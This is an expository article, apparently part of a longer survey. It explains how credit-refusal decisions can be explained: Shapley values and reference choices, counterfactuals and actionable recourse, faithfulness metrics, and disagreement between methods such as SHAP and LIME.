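Conditional replacement avoids most such cases but is harder to compute, because the program must estimate an average for every set of known features. Olsen and Christensen estimated these averages with TabPFN, a network that was trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic tables and does not need retraining for each set. It was more accurate than existing methods in most of their tests and only slightly worse than the best one in the rest. They tested only data with few enough features to go through every set.

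Knowing that a lender used SHAP isn't enough to tell which version it used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement but suggested independent replacement as an approximation. The tree software described in 2019 used a conditional calculation by default and offered an independent option. The four conditions determine how to divide v only once someone has chosen what v is. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the variety of versions means the uniqueness proof gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

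### Compared with whom?

The choice of reference can change the explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same. These are the applicant's Shapley values in the interacting model for three different references:

| Reference | Its score | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four problems | −6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| High utilisation only | −6 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
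| Average of all 16 possible files | −2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The lender would approve both individual reference cases, which have the same score. Yet the main reason is the delinquency when the applicant is compared with one case, and the short history when compared with the other. The two models also divide the points differently under the average reference, where the additive model would give history and utilisation only 1 point each.

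The choice of reference group matters even when features don't interact. In an additive model, a feature's share is its points multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference group's average. If a delinquency is worth 3 points and half of the reference group has one, the applicant's delinquency contributes 1.5 points.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect in simulated credit-bureau data. They trained a boosted-tree model and compared each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. One method chose the 50 at random from that group, and the other chose those most similar to the refused applicant, judged by how often the model's trees placed them in the same leaves. One applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards:

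| | Random narrow passes | Similar narrow passes |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a delinquency | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large, but switching the comparison group changed the leading factor for 32 percent of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same comparison group, changed it for only about 7 percent. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors. The calculation cannot determine which group is appropriate, and official guidance on US credit notices describes more than one.

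The study also treats the credit limit, balance and utilisation as a single block. Any two of them determine the third, so changing one alone would create an inconsistent file. With six blocks, an exact calculation needs only 64 scores per reference case. Grouping the three loses some detail, because the result doesn't show whether the applicant's balance was too high or the limit too low.

The study mainly concerns a different measure, *conditional weight of evidence*, which is the change in the log-odds of default from learning one block when the rest of the file is already known. For the applicant in the table, it was 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit. The calculation doesn't use a group of passing applicants. However, these values don't divide up a total. If a file records the same delinquency twice, each record has a value of zero, because the other already contains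 the information. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore present the measure as a description of the evidence of default risk in the file, not as a reason for refusal, which has to account for the gap between two scores.

### Reporting joint effects separately

An ordinary Shapley value combines a feature's effect on its own with its effect in combination with other features. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues proposed *SHAP interaction values*, which separate the two. For each pair of features, they measure how much more the two contribute together than separately, averaged over the possible states of the other features. A feature's main effect is what remains of its Shapley value after its interaction values are subtracted.

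With the original reference profile, this does distinguish the two small models. In the additive model, the main effects are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, and every joint effect is zero. In the interacting model, history and utilisation have main effects of zero and a joint effect of 4, so the pair would come first in the list of reasons.

Including the joint effects of pairs of features makes the explanation much longer, though. Four features produce 4 main effects and 6 joint effects, for a total of 10 numbers. Twenty features produce 210 numbers, and a hundred produce 5,050. Computing them by sampling is also slow. For the kidney disease data, the 2019 estimate was over three years of processor time. TreeSHAP makes the calculation practical for tree-based models.

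Pairs may not be enough either. Suppose a model adds 6 points only when three particular problems occur together. The pairwise method would give each pair 3 points and each problem a main effect of −1, although no problem or pair has any effect on its own. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, developed an efficient way to calculate the joint effects of any number of features in tree models. A full list for 20 features would have more than a million entries, so an explanation short enough to read has to leave out or merge some of them.

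### A counterpart for neural networks

A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its inputs, so a program can calculate its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. *Integrated gradients*, a method from 2017, moves in a straight line from the reference case *x*′ to the explained case *x* and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

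Here α is the fraction of the route covered so far. As with Shapley values, the shares add up to the difference between the two outputs, and features that the model ignores get zero. Sundararajan and Najmi note that the method doesn't work for tree ensembles, whose outputs jump from one value to another and have no useful gradient.

If the four problems in the interacting model can vary smoothly between 0 and 1, the gradient for history is 4α, which averages 2 over the route. The shares are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods would differ if the joint effect of history and utilisation grew with the square of utilisation. Integrated gradients would then assign two-thirds of that effect to utilisation, while Shapley values would still divide it equally.

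## What would have had to be different for the loan to be approved?

A *counterfactual explanation* names a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision, which even an exact division of the 9.5 points doesn't do. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have been approved on £45,000. They proposed such explanations while lawyers were debating whether European data protection law entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions. A lender can give a counterfactual explanation without describing the inside of the model, which may contain millions of parameters.

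### The nearest approved case

Many changes would reverse a refusal, so the method looks for the smallest. Wachter and colleagues search for an altered file *x*′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is the applicant's real file, *f* is the model and *y*′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises moving far from the real file. If λ is small, the search can settle on a file that is close to the real one but still misses the needed score, so the program repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to *y*′.

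The distance *d* has to put pounds, years and percentages on one scale:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. A £5,000 change in income counts for little if incomes vary widely. Summing absolute rather than squared differences also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

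The answer can depend on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. They then asked what would give an average prediction to a below-average student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the answer was a test score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops near 4. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose to 34.9.

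Two of the five students in the demonstration were Black, and for both, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white. This showed that the network depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that the model doesn't use it.

### Two models, two answers

For the refused applicant, let distance be the number of problems corrected, with the cut-off still at 0.

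| Corrected | Additive model | Interacting model |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.5 (refused) | −0.5 (approved) |
| High utilisation | 1.5 (refused) | −0.5 (approved) |
| Delinquency | 0.5 (refused) | 0.5 (refused) |
| Many inquiries | 1 (refused) | 1 (refused) |
| Delinquency and inquiries | −2 (approved) | −2 (approved) |

Approval requires any two corrections in the additive model, but correcting either the history or the utilisation is enough in the interacting model. The nearest counterfactuals therefore differ between the two models, even though the models have identical Shapley values. In the interacting model, they leave out the delinquency, although it has the largest Shapley value.

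Counterfactuals differ between these models only because the models make different decisions. A third model, a scorecard, starts at −10 and adds 4 for a short history, 4 for high utilisation, 3 for a delinquency and 2.5 for many inquiries. It has no interactions, yet it gives the applicant the same score of 3.5 and makes the same decision as the interacting model on all 16 possible files. Every counterfactual is therefore the same for both. Their Shapley values still differ; the scorecard's are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. Counterfactuals show which changes would turn a refusal into an approval, but they reveal little about how the model calculates the score.

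### Searching larger models

In a linear model with continuous features, the smallest change under the MAD-weighted distance usually involves only the feature with the largest product of weight and MAD. If that feature reaches its limit before the decision changes, the feature with the next-largest product changes too. For features that change in whole steps, such as the number of credit cards, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, list the permitted new values of each feature, assign a penalty to each value and pass the problem to an integer-programming solver. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the lowest-penalty combination that would change the decision, or to prove that none existed.

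Tree ensembles are harder to search. Their splits divide each feature into intervals, and all values in an interval are treated the same, so the search is over a finite but enormous number of combinations. The problem is NP-hard, according to *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019). That survey describes a shortcut that finds a change big enough to flip one tree's output and then checks whether the ensemble's output flips too, which it may not, because the same change can alter the other trees' outputs.

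Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* that approximate methods for tree ensembles regularly recommend far more change than necessary, sometimes over ten times as much. Their program finds the smallest change that works and proves that it is the smallest. It requires the altered application to land in exactly one leaf of every tree, and a constraint solver discards combinations of leaves that contradict each other. For one type of random forest, with 100 trees up to five questions deep, the median search time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets.

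The smallest change can still produce an unrealistic file. On two credit datasets, a separate outlier detector flagged about 30 percent of the changed files as outliers. When Khouna and colleagues made the program avoid such files, its median running time on those datasets rose from about 3 seconds to 12 or 13.

The software that trains a neural network's weights can instead hold them fixed and adjust the inputs. Wachter and colleagues did this with Adam, a standard training algorithm. The search can get stuck on a change that is larger than necessary, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result, though a smaller change might still exist. On photographs, much the same search produces *adversarial examples*, in which changes too faint for people to notice make a network mislabel the picture. Such changes are useless as explanations, even though they may be mathematically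 the closest.

Model size and interactions between features make it harder to find the smallest change that would get the loan approved, but finding some change that works can remain easy. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) reports that its search methods succeeded for every person and every class of model it tested. Anyone with access to the model can check that a change works by scoring the altered application, but checking that no smaller change would work requires another search.

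### Which of the possible answers?

Under the additive model, the applicant has six equally near answers, one for each pair of problems. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one, so the lender chooses which to give. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that this gives lenders a new kind of power. Lenders usually set an interest rate as well as deciding whether to approve the loan, and a lender could describe the changes that lead to whichever rate earns it the most.

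A finer measure of distance would break the ties, but somewhat arbitrarily. Barocas and colleagues observe that an extra year in a job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular applicant.

Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several varied counterfactuals and letting the person choose. Ustun and colleagues wrote a program that systematically builds such a list, called a *flipset*. It finds the easiest change that would reverse the decision, rules out that combination of features, and searches again. One person refused by their most accurate credit-card model would have been approved with a latest payment of $790 instead of $0, or with a payment of $515 and one more month with a zero balance.

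Longer lists reveal more of the model, which lenders may want to keep secret. A reader who knows that correcting a problem never hurts an application can work out the interacting model's decision on all 16 files from a list of three entries (history alone, utilisation alone, or delinquency and inquiries together).

### Changes nobody can make

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a hypothetical 55-year-old who is told that the bank would have approved the loan for someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant could use this to challenge the bank for age discrimination, but not to get a loan next year. Cancelling some credit cards would be a change the applicant could make.

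*Actionable recourse* restricts the search to such changes. Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can act on. Their optimisation program finds the lowest-cost action *a* for which the model approves the altered file *x* + *a*, where *a* must belong to a set of permitted actions. That set might rule out any change in age and allow education only to increase. If no permitted action leads to approval, the person has no recourse under that model.

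Suppose the refused applicant can reduce only utilisation and inquiries in the near future. Reducing utilisation is enough for approval under the interacting model, but the applicant has to reduce both under the additive model, which brings that model's score to −1. If the lender tightened the cut-off from 0 to −2, the applicant could no longer qualify under the additive model. The applicant could still qualify under the interacting model by reducing both, which gives a score of −3.

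Even a readable model can leave people without recourse, meaning that no change they could make would get them approved. Ustun and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, with a penalty that removes weak features. Strengthening the penalty barely affected accuracy, but some people lost all recourse. Among those who still had recourse, the largest shift the typical person had to make in any one feature rose from at least 20 percentiles to at least 39. The researchers traced the loss of recourse to a feature recording whether someone had *ever* defaulted, and suggested recording recent defaults instead.

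Another test left people under 35 out of the training data. The typical young adult then needed a shift of 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) proposes training credit models to equalise the effort required of different groups, while keeping track of credit risk and profit.

A permitted change can also be bad advice. One flipset that Ustun and colleagues printed for a 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late, up from none, because that change would raise the applicant's score. Barocas and colleagues add that a model may score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay in a job longer could pass the favoured range before reapplying.

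### Changing the file and changing the facts

A counterfactual explanation assumes that everything else in the file stays the same, but a person often can't change one input without changing others. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that a higher income would have been enough and takes a better-paid job. The new job resets the length of employment, which the model also uses, and the lender refuses again.

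*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives a numerical example. A lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. If only one input changes, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this situation save 30 percent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also lifts the balance to $28,000, which brings the total to exactly $225,000. The counterfactual that changes only salary therefore gives a raise of $25,000 when $10,000 would be enough.

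The error can also make the required change look too small. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant whose income exceeds it by only 0.5. A raise of 0.5 would be enough if spending stayed the same, but if spending rises by half of any increase in income, the applicant needs a raise of 1. If spending rises by as much as income, no raise will be enough.

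Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest *action* and calculate its knock-on effects before consulting the lender's model. Each feature that the person doesn't act on directly gets the value

new value = old value + f(its causes after the action) − f(its causes before)

where *f* now describes how the world produces that feature. The new balance above is 25,000 + 0.3 × 85,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 28,000. This approach also makes room for features that a person can change only indirectly, such as a credit score. Karimi and colleagues proved that advice taken straight from a counterfactual is generally certain to work only if the features acted on don't affect any others.

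Researchers compared nearest counterfactuals with a causal method for 50 people whom a model had classed as risky in a German credit dataset. Acting on the nearest counterfactual took more effort than following the causal method's advice, on average 39 percent more for a logistic regression and 65 percent more for a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the counterfactual was to be six years older, while the causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. The causal method relies on a diagram that the researchers assumed and equations that they fitted by linear regression, so its advice may fail if the diagram is wrong.

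Wachter and colleagues had anticipated the objection, and replied that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public, and that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records, where an error in one entry needn't affect any other. This reply works for explaining the decision, because "With a balance of $30,000 in the file, the model would have approved you" is true whatever causes people to save. But the lender needs causal knowledge to turn that statement into advice. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes between a refused applicant asking which factors led to the rejection and asking how to improve their chances next time.

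Lenders rarely know the causal equations, so *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) proposes looking for the easiest action whose estimated probability of getting the loan approved is high enough.

### When the applicant comes back

Lenders regularly retrain their models, for example after a recession, so the applicant may face a different model when they reapply. By design, the nearest counterfactual lies just inside the approval border, so a small shift in the model can turn the approval into a refusal. An applicant who corrects only utilisation scores −0.5 on the interacting model and is approved. If retraining moved the model's starting score from −6 to −5, the same applicant would score 0.5 and be refused. Correcting the inquiries as well would bring the score to −2, a comfortable margin, but the applicant would have to change more.

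According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law could treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who made the stated changes would get the loan even if the model had changed. The lender would then bear the risk that retraining alters the decision. A technical alternative is to look for changes that would lead many models to approve the loan. *ElliCE* (2026) seeks provable guarantees that such changes work across a *Rashomon set*, a collection of different models that fit the data about equally well.

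The applicant's circumstances change too, even if the model doesn't. Plečko and colleagues compare a second application to retaking an exam. A student who starts attending office hours before the retake has the same ability but may have slept better or worse. Earlier causal methods treated the second attempt as a repeat of the first with one thing changed. The 2026 method models the two attempts as related but not identical. It can estimate how closely the results are linked from records of the same people before and after they acted. Few lenders would have such records in their training data, because an ordinary credit dataset records each applicant once.

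## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

A list of contributions is harder to check than a counterfactual explanation. If a lender reports that a delinquency added 3 points to an applicant's risk score, there is usually no record of the true contribution to compare it with. If the lender could get the true contribution directly from its model, it would not need an explanation method. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) treat this as a case of the *oracle problem* in software testing, where nobody can specify the correct output in advance.

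Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They change some of the applicant's features, see how the score changes, and check whether the explanation would have led a reader to expect that result. They have devised many such tests, whose names don't reliably indicate what they measure. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found papers using the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

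### Four common measures

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the contributions as predictions. If a program resets some of the applicant's features to their reference values, the score should fall by the sum of those features' contributions. *Infidelity* is the average squared error of these predictions:

infidelity = average over changes I of [ Σ φᵢIᵢ − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

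Here *x* is the applicant's file, *s* is the model's score, φᵢ is the contribution of feature *i*, and I is the change subtracted from the file. With on/off features, Iᵢ is 1 for each problem that the program removes and 0 for the rest. Zero is the best possible result. The tester has to choose which changes to average over.

*Faithfulness correlation*, from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), is more lenient. It draws random sets S of a fixed size, resets the features in each set, and correlates the actual falls in the score with the predicted ones:

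faithfulness correlation = corr over sets S of [ s(x) − s(x without S), Σ φᵢ for i in S ]

The best result is 1. Contributions that were all half the right size would still get it.

Two more measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for systems that pick out the passages of a text that support a prediction. They ignore the sizes of the contributions and test only the set of features, R, that the explanation names:

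comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features should lower the score. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because keeping only the important features should barely change the score. *ERASER* deletes words and uses the probability of the predicted class. For a loan file, the equivalent is to reset features to the reference profile and use the risk score.

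### Opposite verdicts on one refusal

Here are two explanations of the interacting model's refusal. The first gives the Shapley values, which are 2 for the short history, 2 for high utilisation, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. The second lists how far the score falls when the applicant corrects each problem alone, which is 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 in the same order.

| Measure | Shapley values | One-at-a-time effects |
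|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, resetting one problem at a time | 2 | 0 |
| Infidelity, resetting all four together | 0 | 16 |
| Correlation, sets of one | −0.75 | 1 |
| Correlation, sets of two | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| Correlation, sets of three | 0.95 | −0.92 |

When the program resets only the history, the score falls by 4, but the Shapley value predicts a fall of 2, for a squared error of 4. The same happens with utilisation. The other two predictions are exact, so the mean squared error is 2. When the program resets all four problems, the score falls by 9.5. The Shapley values add up to exactly that, while the one-at-a-time effects add up to 13.5, for a squared error of 16. Faithfulness correlation also gives a different result as the sets grow.

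In the additive model, the two lists are identical, so there is nothing to dispute.

Yeh and colleagues proved that such reversals follow from how infidelity is defined. One-at-a-time effects minimise infidelity if the test changes one feature at a time, and Shapley values minimise it if the test weights sets of features as Kernel SHAP does. If the test only resets all features at once, any list of attributions with the right total gets a perfect result, even one that assigns all 9.5 points to the inquiries. An infidelity score therefore means little without the list of changes used to compute it.

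Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree too. Suppose that an explanation may name only two problems:

| Problems named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| History and utilisation | 4 | 5.5 |
| History and delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |

History and delinquency have the best comprehensiveness of the three pairs and the worst sufficiency. The joint effect of history and utilisation requires both features, so it is lost whether history is removed or kept without utilisation. In the additive model, the two measures add up to 9.5 for every pair, so the pair with the highest comprehensiveness also has the lowest, and therefore best, sufficiency.

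### What does the explanation claim?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements need not be errors. They describe a faithfulness test by three choices:

- *comparisons*: which altered files to compare with the real one;
- *assessment*: what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
- *aggregation*: how to combine the results into one number.

For infidelity, the comparisons are files with the chosen changes, the assessment is the negative squared error, and the aggregation is an average. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form and checked that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

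| Measure | A good explanation is one where |
|---|---|
| Infidelity | contributions predict the changes in the score |
| Faithfulness correlation | contributions rise and fall with the changes in the score |
| Comprehensiveness | removing the named features lowers the score |
| Area over the perturbation curve | removing features in order of importance lowers the score quickly |
| Prediction gap on important features | disturbing the top features moves the score a lot |
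| Sufficiency | the named features alone keep the score high |
| Insertion curve | restoring features in order of importance raises the score quickly |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | disturbing the remaining features hardly moves the score |

They argue that we can judge an explanation's accuracy only against a definite claim, and that neither a list of features nor a set of numbers makes its claim explicit. A list may mean that the decision depends on these features, or that they are enough to produce it. The numbers may predict what happens when each feature changes alone, or only rank the features. The general requirement that explanations be faithful doesn't specify which reading is right, so two measures can both meet it and still disagree.

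Shanklin and colleagues consider two other possible causes. People might hold rival theories of faithfulness, one of which might, for example, require the explanation to match the model's internal computation. Or the measures might be imperfect estimates of one agreed quantity. They reject both for these eight measures because all eight judge an explanation by the model's scores but define different quantities. They recommend choosing a measure that suits the explanation's purpose and justifying the choice, as they try to do for American credit notices.

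This fits the refused applicant's case well. "Your short history accounts for 2 points" correctly states the history's share of the gap between two scores, but it doesn't predict how much correcting the history would change the score. Once the lender says which it means, anyone with the formula can check the statement. But Shanklin and colleagues picked the eight measures for their variety and left out tests that alter the model itself, so they haven't shown that every disagreement between measures has this cause.

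### Or are the measures unreliable?

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) take a harsher view in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, concluding that the measures are not reliable enough for real use. They tested the measures on decision trees, whose workings are open to inspection, so they could supply explanations they knew to be perfect. In two experiments on public datasets of 52,000 images, every measure scored these explanations as unfaithful. The best score was 30 percent away from the value a perfect explanation should receive.

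Measures of whether an explanation is true to the model can also disagree often. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail measures to explanations written by language models. On one question-answering dataset, the measures gave opposite results about 48 percent of the time, averaged over four models. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which looks at tabular data, warns that the number of available measures leaves users unsure how to proceed.

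Differences in purpose don't easily explain the decision-tree result, since a measure should recognise some kind of perfect explanation. But knowing how a model works doesn't always tell us what the perfect explanation is. We know the interacting model's whole formula and can still defend two different lists of contributions. A tree's questions usually interact too, so whoever defines the correct explanation may have to decide how to divide credit among them.

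When a model simply adds up the effects of its features, the correct explanation is beyond dispute. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) tests explanation methods on such models, and notes that many other tests don't guarantee that an explanation is faithful to the model's exact behaviour. Failure on an additive model is good reason to doubt a method, but a method that passes may still mislead on a model with interactions, because both of the lists above are exactly right for the additive model.

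Yeh and colleagues controlled the training data so that they would know which part of an image a network used. They put a picture of a bird or a frog in one half of each image and a caption in the other. One network learned to use only the picture. For a second network, they made the pictures unreliable, so it learned to use only the caption. Sixteen people then looked at explanations and guessed which half a network was using.

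| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient, averaged over noisy copies | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Explanation built to minimise infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Lower infidelity was associated with better guesses, which is evidence in the measure's favour. But the winning explanation had an advantage, because the researchers built it around changes to the left or right half of the image, and those halves were the only two possible answers.

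Another approach is to test the measures against nonsense. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's *diagnosticity* as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

diagnosticity = P(measure prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Applying this definition requires already knowing which explanation is more faithful, which is the original problem. The study avoids this by comparing ordinary explanations with random ones. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), comprehensiveness and sufficiency performed better than the other measures. These two measures therefore capture more than noise, but telling an ordinary explanation from a random one is an easy test, and passing it doesn't show that a measure can help anyone choose between two sensible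 explanations.

A similar minimum test for explanation methods is that scrambling part of a network should change the explanations of its outputs. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of an image classifier and compared the explanations before and after. For four established methods, the rank correlation was 0.18 or less when they kept the signs of the contributions, but about 0.6 when they ignored them. By the second measure, the explanations changed too little, given that the randomised layer had produced the classifier's answer.

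### Consistency tests

Spieker and colleagues test explanations with *metamorphic testing*, a method from software engineering that doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. The tester specifies relations that should hold between outputs and counts the violations. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine quality, and kept the 16 most accurate for house prices and the 27 most accurate for wine. They used SHAP and LIME to explain 50 predictions from each of these models.

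| Violation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature doesn't move the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| The effects of the top two features are out of proportion to their contributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The order of the features was much more trustworthy than the sizes of the contributions. The methods also did far better than random contributions. But 26 to 33 percent of the features that an explanation treated as irrelevant still noticeably shifted the prediction or the explanation when changed.

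Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation doesn't always mean the method has failed. In the interacting model, the refused applicant's Shapley values would violate the first relation. They rank the delinquency first and the short history joint last, but correcting the history moves the score by 4, while correcting the delinquency moves it by 3. A test that changes one feature at a time favours explanations that describe the effect of each change alone.

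### Files unlike any in the training data

All of these tests rely on the model's response to altered inputs, so, like LIME, they can feed it files that could not exist. If the score falls sharply when a program resets utilisation but leaves the card balance at the limit, utilisation may matter to the model, or the model may behave erratically on a contradictory file.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this objection part of its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. The explanation must predict the effects of a given family of input changes to within a set tolerance (*agreement*), and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way (*validity*). If the test hides words, for example, the training data must include texts with hidden words. A credit model trained only on complete files would not meet the validity condition for a test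 that deletes features. Resetting features to realistic values may come closer to meeting it, if the combinations are realistic too.

ROAR (remove and retrain) removes the features named in the explanation from the data and retrains the model, so that an application without them is no longer unusual compared with the training data. But this tests a different model from the one that refused the applicant, and the new model may use a correlated feature in place of a missing one.

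Strange inputs also make it possible to game the metrics. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can be inflated without changing a model's accuracy.

### When explanation methods disagree

Most people who use these tools meet a simpler form of the problem, in which two methods give different reasons for the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

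Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since a LIME weight and a Shapley value are different things. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

For the refused applicant in the interacting model, SHAP's top two features are the delinquency and the inquiries, while those of LIME with a narrow neighbourhood (*p* = 0.9) are history and utilisation. Their feature agreement at *k* = 2 is therefore 0, compared with 1 in the additive model.

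Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, using enough samples to rule out noise as the main cause of disagreement. On a neural network trained on criminal justice records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, perhaps because longer lists of features can differ in more ways. On both datasets, disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, and the researchers suggest that it may grow with model complexity.

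Their other results complicate that suggestion. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 percent of the top words in the same position. Yet LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on a large image classifier when the features were regions of a picture. On the same classifier, two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. The choice of features and of methods to compare seems to have mattered at least as much as the model.

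Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people, about half of them from industry, and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Matching intuition makes an explanation plausible, but a false explanation can be plausible too. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used their own rules of thumb to choose a method, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

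Stability is a weak guide to faithfulness, although some participants preferred a method for its stability. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changed, whatever the input, would be perfectly stable. Methods do differ in stability. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, LIME's contributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most reported disagreements are weak evidence about the quality of either method, because the methods compute different quantities. It proposes that the user first check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compare their reference cases and their ways of replacing missing features, and then measure the sampling error of each. The user should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these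 match. LIME and SHAP would fail these checks for the refused applicant, because LIME averages over a neighbourhood and SHAP divides up a gap between two scores.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This changes the model and doesn't establish that the shared explanation is right. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares SHAP and LIME on the German loan data, treats agreement as evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, and disagreement as a reason to investigate further. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but methods can also miss the same thing. SHAP and LIME with a wide neighbourhood agree about the refused applicant, and both miss the interaction between history and utilisation.

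## Did explanation tools work equally well on simple and complex credit models?

American lenders must identify the main reasons for each credit refusal. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested how well commercial and open-source tools did this for simple and complex models, using real credit records. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, collaborated on the project with researchers at the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Its funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth. The results, first published in April 2022 and updated in July 2023, describe the tools of that period.

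### Four models and 3,000 refused applicants

The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus. The researchers trained models on the records of people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, to predict who would default within two years of opening an account. Default meant a serious delinquency on any card, a card debt the lender had written off, or bankruptcy.

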